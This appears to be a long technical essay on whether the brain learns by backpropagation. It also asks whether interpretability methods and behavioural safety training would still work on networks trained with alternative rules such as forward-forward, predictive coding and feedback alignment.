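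One difficulty for the theory is that if a change in a neuron's activity represents an error, the same change can't also represent movement in the outside world. *Brains and backprop* mentions evidence that the brain represents the two separately. Some patients with brain damage can tell that a car has been in two different places but cannot see it move, which suggests that separate neurons detect motion.

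Francioni's results best fit theories such as dendritic localized learning, in which errors arrive at a separate part of the neuron. Jang's results fit theories in which a change over time represents the error. Neither result supports the confident claim that the brain does nothing like backpropagation.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Another way to investigate the brain's learning rule is to train copies of the same network, each with a different rule, and see which copy responds to images most like a brain does. Researchers usually make this comparison with representational similarity analysis. They show the same images to the network and to people in a brain scanner. For every pair of images, they measure how much the network's two responses differ and how much the brain's do. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences.

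*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared four learning rules and an untrained network in this way. All were small convolutional networks, and the trained ones learned from 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. The brain data came from three people who viewed 720 photographs of objects. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process vision, and LOC is a later area that responds to objects.

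| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Score in V1 | Score in LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The untrained network scored highest in V1. It has no learning rule, so its score can come only from its architecture, the images and the method of comparison. If an untrained network does as well as the trained ones, a high score can't be evidence that a network learned the way the brain does.

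The measure was even less informative than this. In August 2026, Leutenegger reported in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* that each image's average brightness alone scored 0.054 in V1, as high as the untrained network. The networks had also trained on images 32 pixels wide but were compared with the brain on images 224 pixels wide. When Leutenegger showed them images at the training size, the untrained network's lead over backpropagation disappeared.

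A third paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), found in November that the lead depended on how the brain data were prepared. Some parts of V1 respond more strongly than others to every image, and the original analysis had left this shared pattern in the data. Removing it reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people, the untrained network was behind by 0.012 under the standard preparation but ahead by 0.116 when Leutenegger left the shared pattern in. Both earlier papers now carry notes that the V1 result is not robust.

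The November paper also tested the networks by fitting a linear model to predict the brain's responses from each network's features. Backpropagation beat the untrained network in all eight people. In the original three-person dataset, it also did better on average than the other three learning rules. But a simple description of the brightness and contrast in different parts of each image beat all the networks. In the larger dataset, its predictions had a typical correlation of 0.417 with the responses in V1, compared with 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network. Because the networks predicted V1 less well than brightness and contrast did, they provide little evidence about how V1 learned.

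Learning had its clearest effect in LOC, where the network trained with backpropagation beat the untrained one, and this result held up in the later analysis. However, the differences between the four learning rules in LOC were too small to be reliable.

Lv and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2024, using a brain-scanning dataset with eight categories of pictures. They concluded that predictive coding and forward-forward learning came closest to the brain. In fully connected networks, the scores were:

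| Rule | Accuracy | Similarity to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward | 55.2% | 0.813 |
| Predictive coding | 57.9% | 0.805 |
| Backpropagation | 67.2% | 0.799 |
| Feedback alignment | 58.0% | 0.796 |
| Local losses | 64.1% | 0.794 |

These scores look much higher than Leutenegger's because Lv and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Eight categories also give only 28 pairs to compare. The study had no untrained network as a baseline, so it can't show whether any of the five rules made the network more like a brain. Differences of 0.02 between the rules' scores are not a good reason to prefer one.

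### Other explanations for human learning

The sceptics have a stronger case on data efficiency. By a common estimate, a child hears no more than about 100 million words before adolescence. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. The comparison is rough, because children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions. But few people doubt that humans learn language from far fewer words than AI models do.

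Architecture also affects how much a network learns from the same examples, so the learning rule doesn't necessarily explain the difference. Using backpropagation, Lv and colleagues got 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network and 73.6% with a convolutional one. The convolutional network did better because its design builds in the assumption that the same small patterns can appear anywhere in an image. Evolution may have built many such assumptions into the brain.

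A commenter on *Brains and backprop* made this point about language. Linguists have long argued that children hear too few sentences to learn grammar from those alone, so they must be born with some of its structure. If so, discovering that children learn by backpropagation would not explain how they learn grammar so quickly, because backpropagation can train many kinds of network. Language models have weakened the claim that grammar can't be learned from examples alone, but they needed far more examples than a child gets.

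Earlier experience also affects how quickly people learn. An adult who learns a new card game in five minutes already knows about cards, turns and winning. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 needed slow training on a huge amount of text, but it could then pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Fast learning in an adult may likewise depend more on what the brain has already learned than on how its synapses change.

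Scale is another possible explanation. In a comment on the 2018 post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could have nearly matched the AI of 2017 within three years if they had 2017's computers, software and data, and a large budget. If he was right, AI had advanced mostly through computing power and practical improvements, while its basic learning algorithm stayed the same.

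The most direct way to test a learning rule is to change only the rule and keep the network and data fixed. Song and colleagues did this and found some support for the sceptics, because predictive coding learned faster than backpropagation on small tasks with few examples. But on large datasets, the alternatives have at best matched backpropagation, and most have done much worse. The brain may use a much better rule, but no proposed model of that rule has shown such an advantage at scale.

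### Hinton's change of view

According to *Brains and backprop*, Geoffrey Hinton gave up for about a decade on the idea that the brain could use backpropagation, because cortical connections lack the necessary symmetry. He returned to the idea because of feedback alignment, which he called a miracle.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He suggested that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us". He still thought the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, but he now saw this as a possible disadvantage for the brain.

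Hinton also argued that digital systems can share what they learn much faster than people can. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each train on different data and then combine their weight changes. Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, a limitation connected to what he calls mortal computation.

The sceptics measure efficiency by how much a system learns from a given amount of data, which favours the brain, while Hinton measures it by how much a system stores per connection, which favours the language model. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds in which to train 100 trillion connections, or 40,000 connections per second. A model with a trillion weights, trained on several trillion tokens of text, has several tokens per weight. Brains therefore have to learn as much as possible from limited experience, while language models have to fit a vast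 amount of text into relatively few weights. A learning rule could be very good at one of these and poor at the other.

Hinton's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. GPT-4 stored more facts than any person partly because it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Much of the brain's wiring is used for abilities such as vision and movement, which a count of known facts leaves out. Digital networks can pool weight changes because of their hardware, so they could still do so if trained with another rule.

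### The argument in late 2026

If the sceptical argument is right, systems trained by backpropagation will reach a limit that better engineering can't remove. In 2018, it was reasonable to think this limit might be close. By late 2026, such systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often completed software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. For the research on brain recordings, Leutenegger used one such system, Anthropic's language model Claude, to refine the analyses, write and run the code, and draft most of the November paper.

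One of the 2018 post's examples is outdated. Its author wrote that humans know not to drive off a cliff without trying it first, and that deep learning algorithms could not match this. Language models can now learn this from text. The post's other example, playing soccer, is harder to dismiss, because describing a game well takes different abilities from playing it.

These achievements show that an AI system can do difficult intellectual work without learning the way a brain does, so the sceptics can no longer treat the brain's learning rule as a general requirement for intelligence. They don't prove that backpropagation is enough for every human ability. The sceptics can still plausibly make the narrower claim that current systems need far more data than people to learn some things, and that a different rule might reduce the amount. This could matter a great deal where data are scarce, as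 with physical skills and rare diseases. Researchers could support this claim by finding a rule that needs much less data than backpropagation to train the same large network to the same level.

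## Whether interpretability methods would still work

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and how it computes its answers. Alignment researchers hope it will reveal problems that don't show in a model's behaviour, such as deception. Most of today's methods examine a finished network and don't use the rule that trained it, so they would usually still run on a network trained without backpropagation. Researchers have barely begun to test whether the methods would find equally useful features in such a network.

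### What the methods require

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field. Five widely used methods have different requirements:

- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a layer's activations (the activities of its units). Researchers must be able to read the activations, and a linear probe finds only what the layer represents in a roughly linear way.
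- A sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its premise, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, is that activations are linear combinations of features.
- In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another and see whether the answer changes. They must be able to set activations as well as read them.
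- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a "politeness" feature that changes a model's style of response. Steering requires control over the activations and a concept that corresponds to a direction.
- Gradient-based attribution calculates how much the output would change with a small change in each input or hidden activity. It requires a known, differentiable forward computation.

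All five methods also depend on stable weights, because their results describe one version of a network. The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns from one version may not fit the next. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers have seldom used sparse autoencoders to follow a network as it trains.

None of these requirements concerns the learning rule. Architecture may be a bigger obstacle, since most networks trained with the alternative rules are not transformers. Barez and colleagues focus on transformers and list transferring methods to other architectures as an open problem.

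### Gradients after training

Gradient-based attribution normally uses backpropagation, but a researcher can run backpropagation on a finished network even if it was trained another way. The slope of the output depends on the weights, not on how the network learned them. In the original two-weight network, the output changes by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each unit of change in the input, whichever rule produced those weights.

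A predictive coding network that runs as a feedforward network at test time therefore poses no special difficulty for these methods. Rosenbaum published software that applies predictive coding to models written in PyTorch, a standard programming library. The trained model is still an ordinary PyTorch model, so all five can run on it unchanged.

The same is true of feedback alignment, although results from one network may not carry over to another. In the earlier example, backpropagation ended with weights of about 0.91 and 1.10, and feedback alignment with −1.12 and −0.89. Both networks give an output of 1 with a slope of 1. But adding 0.1 to the hidden activity raises the first network's output by 0.11 and lowers the second's by 0.09, so a steering vector from one would push the other's output in the wrong direction. Two networks trained by backpropagation from different starting weights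 can differ in the same way, so researchers already have to find steering vectors separately for each network.

### Networks that settle

A recurrent network that must settle is harder to analyse, because each activity depends on the others in a loop. In the Hopfield version of the two-weight network, the hidden activity settles at 1.389 and the output at 1.111. The output's slope with respect to the input is

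0.5 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8²) = 1.111

Differentiating a single forward pass would give 0.4, just over a third of the true value. Researchers can still compute the gradient, but they have to differentiate through all the settling steps or solve an equation at the settled state.

The right way to calculate attribution depends on when the network gives its answer. Hinton tested a recurrent forward-forward network by running it for eight steps with each possible label and averaging the goodness over steps 3 to 5. Attribution for that network would have to follow those three steps. Each image also produces ten sets of activations, one per label, so a probe's result would depend on which label's activations the researcher used.

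Patching and steering need changes too. If a researcher sets the hidden activity of the Hopfield network to 1 but doesn't hold it there, it drifts back to 1.389 and the output returns to 1.111. The patch then seems to have no effect, although the output depends entirely on that unit. Holding the activity at 1 while the output settles gives the correct output of 0.8. When steering, a constant extra input of 0.1 to the hidden unit raises the output by 0.22 in the Hopfield network, compared with 0.08 in the feedforward network, because the loop amplifies it. In networks with several settled states, a patch could also move the activities from one state to another, which would make its effect hard to predict from small tests.

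One advantage of settling networks is that a nudge can measure attribution without a backward pass, because the proof behind equilibrium propagation also works with an input in place of a weight. In the example, a constant downward push of 0.1 on the output lowers the hidden activity from 1.389 to 1.167. Multiplying the drop of 0.222 by the input's weight of 0.5 and dividing by 0.1 gives 1.111, the correct slope. In a larger network, one nudge would give the slopes for all the inputs at once. This could be useful for physical circuits, whose exact equations may be unknown, but it works only if the connections are symmetric and the researcher knows the input weights.

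### Unknown physical components

A forward-forward network can contain a component whose behaviour no one knows. Hinton points out that backpropagation can't pass through such a component unless someone first learns a differentiable model of it. Gradient-based attribution would face the same obstacle after training. Probes and sparse autoencoders would still work on the surrounding layers if researchers could read the activations there, and patching and steering would work if researchers could also set those activations.

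Researchers could estimate the slopes by changing one input at a time. This would take 784 extra runs for an MNIST image and about 150,000 for a cropped ImageNet photograph. Noise would multiply these numbers because each measurement would have to be repeated. Suppose raising a hidden activity by 0.01 raises the output by 0.008, while random noise typically shifts the output by 0.01 from run to run. Measuring the slope to within about 10% would take roughly 310 runs with the change and 310 without it. A larger change would require fewer runs but might not measure the slope at the right point.

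Learning a differentiable model of the component would take less compute, but a model with accurate outputs can still have inaccurate gradients. Lin and colleagues observed something like this in nonlinear DFA, where each helper network stands in for the layers above it. During training, the helpers' outputs grew more like those of the real layers, but the match between their error signals and the true gradients stayed about the same.

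Another option is to train a digital network to copy the whole network's behaviour. Hinton proposed this technique, called distillation, to move what one piece of hardware has learned to another. The new network learns to give the same probabilities as the old one, including those for wrong answers. Researchers could then inspect the copy with every available method. However, Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in very different ways. An analysis of the copy might therefore miss a mechanism in the original.

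### What the layers represent

Interpretability methods could work as intended and still reveal less if other learning rules produce features that are harder to interpret. Some evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who froze trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-32 and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the CIFAR-10 class. Nonlinear DFA made the classes easier to separate than other forms of DFA did, especially in the middle and later layers, and its pattern across layers was closer to backpropagation's. In ResNet-32, some of this resemblance may come from the ordinary gradients within each module. The probes were also trained only to predict the class, which all the networks had learned to predict, whereas alignment researchers want to detect properties that no one trained the network to report.

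Chen measured a seven-layer DTG-FF network, a forward-forward design, in more detail after training it on CIFAR-10. Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.32 bits of information. The table shows how many of these bits Chen could find in each layer's total goodness, and the minimum that a linear probe recovered from squared activities averaged over image patches. The last column gives the accuracy of the layer's own class scores.

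| Layer | Bits in total goodness | Bits recovered by the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.92 | 85.1% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 2.26 | 88.7% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.39 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 2.46 | 91.3% |
| 7 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 91.0% |

Goodness, the most obvious quantity to monitor in a forward-forward network, contained less than a tenth of the information about the class here. This is partly because DTG-FF trains its convolutional layers on the patch scores rather than the total. Someone monitoring such a network would need to read the individual activations, as with a backpropagation network.

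The later layers show little sign that the squaring in the goodness formula puts information in the squares of the activities instead of the activities themselves, where linear probes could miss it. From the fourth layer on, probes on plain averages recovered within 0.1 bits of what probes on squared activities did. In the first layer, the probes on plain averages recovered only 0.50 bits instead of 1.15, but they also had no information about where in the image each response occurred.

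Each layer of this network makes its own prediction, so researchers can see how the answer develops without training a probe. On average, two layers disagreed on 25.1% of test images. Most of the disagreement came from the first layer, which differed from the deeper ones on 54–56% of images, while the last three layers differed from one another on only 3–6%. At least one layer was right on 96.9% of images, compared with 91.5% for the layers' combined prediction. Some early layers therefore had the right answer when the combined prediction was wrong, although seven guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer. Chen measured a single trained network and did not compare it with one trained by backpropagation, so it is unclear whether the learning rule caused the pattern.

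### Sparse activity and sparse weights

In a network with sparse activity, only a few units respond strongly to each input. This could make interpretation easier by leaving fewer units that respond to several unrelated things, which sparse autoencoders are mainly used to untangle. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) summarises earlier studies that found sparse activity, specialised neurons and clearly separated classes in forward-forward networks. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) describes how sparsity develops in a single layer of 2,000 units trained on MNIST. Most weight updates made the activity sparser for more than half of the examples in a batch, whether positive or negative.

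*Contrastive Similarity Matching for Supervised Learning* (2020) compared equilibrium propagation with a related rule that performed about equally well but produced sparser activity. The second network had developed inhibitory connections between units in the same layer, which suppressed weaker responses and could also explain the sparsity. Whatever the cause, the result shows that two networks can have similar accuracy but different internal representations.

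Sparse weights, a separate property, leave fewer connections to trace, and Barez and colleagues list training for them among the ways to make a network interpretable by design. In the Hebbian-style network that Inoue and colleagues described in March 2026, about 90% of the weights were effectively zero, so a hidden unit that could receive input from all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would use only about 78 of them on average.

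But the Hebbian rule wasn't necessary for this. The experimenters had forbidden negative weights, and a backpropagation network under the same restriction also had about 90% of its weights at zero. A third network, trained with an older Hebbian-style rule, had 67% at zero. The restriction also lowered accuracy on MNIST, from 98.3% to 94.5% for the backpropagation network and from 97.5% to 94.2% for the Hebbian network when backpropagation trained its output layer.

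### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Robustness to such attacks can indicate that a network relies on more stable features, but only if the attack was a fair test. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so a network can look robust because the attack used a poor gradient.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (2019) considers this possibility for attacks that use feedback alignment's own error signals. In the original two-weight network, the loss is 0.18, and lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 raises it to 0.205. An attacker who used the feedback weight of −0.3 in place of the forward weight of 0.8 would get the gradient's sign wrong and raise the input instead. Raising the input to 1.1 would improve the answer, reducing the loss to 0.157. The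 network still isn't robust, because anyone who knows its forward weights can calculate the true gradient and attack successfully.

Hiding the parameters can make this protection last longer. *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (2021) cites work in which fine-tuning with DFA on an optical processor increased robustness, and the device kept some of its physical parameters hidden. For alignment, this is a mixed benefit because auditors may not be able to see the hidden parameters either.

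Inoue and colleagues found more direct evidence that a learning rule can affect robustness. They attacked their networks with projected gradient descent, which refined the change to the image over 40 steps. The Hebbian network's accuracy stayed stable until the attack could change each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the backpropagation network's fell sharply. Both networks had only non-negative weights, so that restriction can't explain the difference. However, the comparison left out ordinary backpropagation networks, the kind people use. The networks were also small, and both attacks in the study relied on gradients. An attack that uses only the network's answers would help rule out the possibility that misleading gradients made the Hebbian network look robust.

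Most of the evidence that predictive coding improves robustness comes from adding it to other networks, not from using its learning rule. *Predify* (2021) added predictive coding dynamics to existing image networks, so that their activities kept changing after the first forward pass. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the dynamics ran for more steps, but the networks remained far less robust than the best defended ones. A predictive coding network that runs as a feedforward network at test time has no such dynamics. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024) likewise uses predictive coding to defend another network. *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) compares the learning rules and concludes that predictive coding is more robust than backpropagation, but its argument is about whether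 the weights converge steadily during training, and it does not test the trained network against attacks.

### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis to a network trained by any of the five families of rules. Circuit analysis traces which components work together to produce a behaviour. The closest work is *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, in which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used forward-forward learning to build an interpretability tool. The tool is a three-layer network that takes its input from CLIP, an existing model of images and text. They wanted each neuron to respond to a single concept, and they did not assume that every concept is a direction in CLIP's activations.

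For each neuron, a language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of what the 20 images that activated it most had in common, and two language models then judged whether the explanation fitted each image. Across 430 neurons, the explanations fitted about 83% of the time. Deeper layers seemed to respond to more abstract concepts. One first-layer neuron responded to eggnog, one in the second layer to chains, padlocks and other things that fasten, and one in the third to water in the background.

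These scores are weak evidence about the learning rule. Tang and colleagues scored only neurons whose top images already had similar CLIP embeddings, so typical neurons would probably do worse. Their main results include no comparison with the same tool trained by backpropagation or left untrained. An untrained control matters because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that scores of this general kind can fail to separate a trained network from a random one. CLIP also learned its features through backpropagation.

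A small experiment could test the learning rule directly. It would keep the architecture, data and interpretability tools the same and change only the rule. A five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 would be suitable, because Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding and backpropagation reach nearly the same accuracy there. Matching the accuracy matters, since a worse network may have worse features whatever rule trained it. The experiment could go as follows:

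1. Choose five sets of starting weights. Train one network from each with backpropagation and one with predictive coding, and keep an untrained copy of each.
2. Train sparse autoencoders with identical settings on the same layers of all 15 networks.
3. Measure how many features each autoencoder needs to reconstruct the activations to a fixed accuracy, and how many of its features have a close match in each of the other networks.
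4. Remove or strengthen individual features and measure the effect on the output, with random directions as a control.

The predictive coding updates would have to differ clearly from the gradient, which rules out the fixed-prediction version that Millidge and colleagues tested in 2020.

Comparing the five backpropagation networks with one another would show how much features vary when the learning rule stays the same. This baseline is essential because Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs as a known problem of sparse autoencoders. If the predictive coding networks differed from the backpropagation networks no more than the backpropagation networks differed from one another, and their features affected the output just as strongly, the tools would have passed a first test. If the autoencoders needed many more features, or if changing those features had little effect,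 researchers would have to adapt the tools to the learning rule.

A language model would be a more relevant test for alignment, and nonlinear DFA now makes such a test possible. Lin and colleagues used it to train a small transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and reached a perplexity of 88.0, compared with 84.0 for backpropagation and 229.6 for plain DFA. The nonlinear DFA and backpropagation results are close enough for a useful comparison, although both models are too weak to show the behaviours, such as deception, that alignment researchers most want to detect.

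## Whether behavioural training and testing would still work

Developers make language models safer mainly by training them to behave well, testing them, and releasing copies of the version they tested. This assumes that developers can train the whole network towards an objective they choose, that the model stays the same after testing, and that all its copies behave alike. The learning rule directly affects only how well developers can train the network towards that objective. Whether the model stays the same and its copies behave alike depends more on how people use it and what hardware it runs on.

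### How developers shape a model after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *LoCA* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists instruction tuning, adaptation to a particular field and preference alignment as parts of post-training. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good example answers one token at a time.

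In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. When the scores come from human feedback, people usually compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons.

A score shows how good an answer was but not what the right answer would have been. It can still provide an error at the output. Suppose a model gives three possible replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and happens to pick the second. The simplest methods subtract 1 from the probability of the chosen reply and multiply all three numbers by how far the score was above average:

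- score 1 point above average: errors of 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2
- score 1 point below average: errors of −0.5, 0.7 and −0.2

Gradient descent makes the second reply more likely in the first case and less likely in the other. In the first case, the errors are the same as if the second reply had been labelled correct. The learning rule then has to turn these errors into changes to every weight, as it does in image classification. A rule that works with any output error can therefore, in principle, train a model from human or AI feedback.

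### Objectives under each family of rules

Plain Hebbian rules do not correct errors, as Gong and colleagues note, so they give developers no way to set an objective. Three-factor rules can use any score as their broadcast signal, but a single signal gives poor guidance to a large network. Hinton points out that when a method reinforces helpful random variations, the learning rate must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of weights or activities varied, because each one's effect is hard to detect among the others. By that reasoning, a network with a billion varied weights would need a learning rate a thousand times smaller than one with a million.

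In forward-forward learning, developers set the objective by choosing the positive and negative data. Human comparisons between answers would fit this well, with the preferred answer as the positive example and the rejected one as the negative. But the network would learn to score answers and would still need a way to generate them.

Games with a small set of actions avoid this problem because the network can score every action. *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025) describes a network in which every layer receives the state of the game and a possible action. Each layer uses the root mean square of its activities to estimate the action's value, meaning the future reward expected from it. This method did better than conventional value learning with backpropagation in most of the games tested. A language model chooses from tens of thousands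 of tokens at every step, so scoring them one by one would take far more computation.

Feedback alignment works with any loss that is differentiable with respect to the network's output. Predictive coding with clamped outputs is more restrictive because it needs a target output, which a score alone doesn't provide. Even with a target, developers could not choose the loss function.

Equilibrium propagation avoids this restriction because nudging works with any differentiable cost. A below-average score would reverse the nudge, pushing the output away from the chosen answer. The centred version already uses reversed nudges, so low scores should pose no new problem in principle.

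| Family | How developers could set the objective | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | not at all with plain rules, any score with three-factor rules | one signal guides a large network poorly |
| Forward-forward | choice of positive and negative data | layers learn to score answers, not write them |
| Feedback alignment | any loss with a slope at the output | random feedback does not fit a pretrained network |
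| Predictive coding, clamped | target outputs | a score provides no target |
| Equilibrium propagation | any cost with a slope at the output | long settling |

### Fine-tuning with direct feedback alignment

Feedback alignment usually works because the forward weights adapt to the random feedback during training. A pretrained network already has weights that developers want to keep, and these are unrelated to a new random matrix. In a frozen language model, Xia and colleagues measured an average cosine of about −0.005 between the random feedback signal and the true gradient, so the feedback gave almost no useful direction.

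Lee and Lee (2026), in *Enabling Fine-Tuning of Direct Feedback Alignment via Feedback-Weight Matching*, solve this by fitting the feedback to the pretrained weights before fine-tuning starts. Consider a chain of three weights, the second of which is 0.4 and the third 0.8. Backpropagation multiplies the output error by 0.8 to reach the second hidden unit, and by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to reach the first. Feedback-weight matching works as follows:

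1. Set the second unit's feedback weight to 0.8, the same as the output weight.
2. Choose the first unit's feedback weight so that the product of the two feedback weights equals 0.4. This gives 0.5.
3. Reset the forward weights to fit the feedback. In the chain they already fit, but in a large network the match is only approximate.
4. Fine-tune with ordinary direct feedback alignment (DFA).

The first unit's feedback weight of 0.5 is larger than the correct 0.32 but has the right sign. The method copies weight information once, at the start, which would be a problem for a brain but isn't for engineers. Resetting the forward weights could also lose some of what the network learned in pretraining.

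In one test, a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 learned to recognise house numbers, reaching 82.67% accuracy with matching and 74.70% with standard DFA. In another, BERT-Small, a small language model, rated how similar two sentences were. The correlation between its ratings and the correct scores was 0.76 with matching and 0.10 without it. Lee and Lee's method still performs worse than backpropagation, and both tasks are far simpler than training an assistant's behaviour.

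Xia and colleagues applied their method, LoCA, to much larger models. LoCA runs one ordinary backward pass on sample data and uses it to fit a feedback matrix for each transformer block. This raised the cosine similarity with the true gradient to between 0.3 and 0.5 on those data. LoCA then trains only small added matrices, called adapters, with no further backward passes through the model.

LoCA had a lower loss than LoRA, a standard way to train adapters by backpropagation, in 16 of 25 comparisons on models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Each comparison was based on a single run. But in 22 of the 23 comparisons with a usable accuracy figure, LoCA improved accuracy only 69–97% as much as LoRA did. In the two without a usable figure, LoRA reduced the loss but made the answers much worse. On yes-or-no questions, the 14-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 36.4% with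 LoRA and rose slightly to 86.4% with LoCA. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour with either method.

### Reaching the whole network

A simpler method sends the output error straight to the last few layers of a language model, as if the layers in between did nothing. In *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026) tested this signal in six models. They found that it had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.59 with the true gradient in the last quarter of the layers, but matched it poorly in earlier layers. They used the method to train three models on 50 million tokens of specialised text.

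| Model and text | Perplexity, late layers only | Perplexity, full fine-tuning | General benchmarks, late layers only | General benchmarks, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, mathematics | −6.3% | −11.4% | +0.91 points | −6.19 points |
| Qwen3-8B, science | −6.6% | −37.7% | −0.14 points | −0.46 points |
| Falcon3-7B, mathematics | −3.0% | −16.9% | −0.22 points | −2.56 points |

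Full fine-tuning with backpropagation improved the models more on the specialised text but did more damage to their general abilities. Both effects depend partly on which layers are trained. When Patil and colleagues used backpropagation to train only the late layers of OLMo, perplexity fell by 8.4% and benchmark scores rose by 0.94 points. Restricting training to late layers therefore accounts for 3.0 points of the 5.1-point gap in perplexity reduction, and the approximate error signal accounts for the other 2.1.

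This restriction could be a disadvantage for safety training. If earlier layers contribute to an unwanted behaviour, training only the late layers might suppress it in familiar situations but leave its source in place. Patil and colleagues did not test this; they trained only on ordinary text prediction. They note that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training would each need a newly derived error signal.

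### Reinforcement learning with excitatory and inhibitory streams

*Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reinforcement learning. Its network has an excitatory and an inhibitory stream, and its weights can't change sign, in keeping with Dale's law. The network learns by error diffusion, a relative of DFA that uses no random feedback matrices. Each hidden unit receives the error of a single output, and outputs are assigned to hidden units in rotation. With three outputs, for example, hidden units 1, 4 and 7 receive the first output's error.

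Yamada and colleagues combined this rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have also used to train language models from human feedback. PPO turns rewards into errors at the output, and error diffusion carries them to the hidden layers. In three of the four tasks, the network had to make a simulated body run, and the fourth, Craftax, is a game of open-ended exploration. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

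| Task | Backpropagation | DFA | Error diffusion, fixed signs | Error diffusion, free signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,520 | 5,581 | 5,494 | 3,498 |
| Ant | 6,740 | – | 6,891 | 7,616 |
| Humanoid | 8,478 | – | 6,670 | 9,804 |
| Craftax | 27.0 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 23.0 |

The network with fixed signs scored more than 50% higher than backpropagation on HalfCheetah. But error diffusion without the sign restriction did no better than backpropagation there, so the learning rule alone doesn't explain the lead. On Ant and Humanoid, scores varied so much between runs that the differences are hard to interpret.

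Backpropagation was clearly ahead on Craftax, the most complex task. Yamada and colleagues suggest that giving each hidden unit the error of just one output may be too coarse when an agent must work out which of its earlier actions mattered. Training an assistant to carry out long tasks poses a similar problem, so the Craftax result is probably more relevant to alignment than the results on the running tasks. But all these networks learned from scratch in simulations, without human or AI judgements.

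### Learning during use

Testing a model before release is useful because its weights normally stay fixed afterwards. Local rules such as forward-forward learning make it easier for a model to keep learning after release, because they need no backward pass through the network.

Such learning could also be fast. Hinton showed that a forward-forward layer can reach any chosen goodness for a particular input in one step. A layer with a goodness of 5 would reach 20 by doubling its activities. Hinton suggested that a deep network could learn a lot from a single example this way, although his experiments did not use this property. In a deployed model, one unusual conversation might then change behaviour that developers had already tested.

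The experiments on OLMo show how unpredictable later learning can be, even with backpropagation. Three full fine-tuning runs used the same text but differed in random starting values and the order of the data. The first lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1.5 points, and the others by 8.2 and 8.9. Testing only the first model would have given a poor idea of the other two.

Local rules don't prevent this kind of forgetting. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* trained networks with local rules on the MNIST digits in stages. Without practice on earlier digits, their accuracy fell to chance. When the networks generated their own practice examples, they reached 86.8% accuracy on MNIST but only 37.0% on CIFAR-10. A deployed model that kept learning might lose its safety training in the same way.

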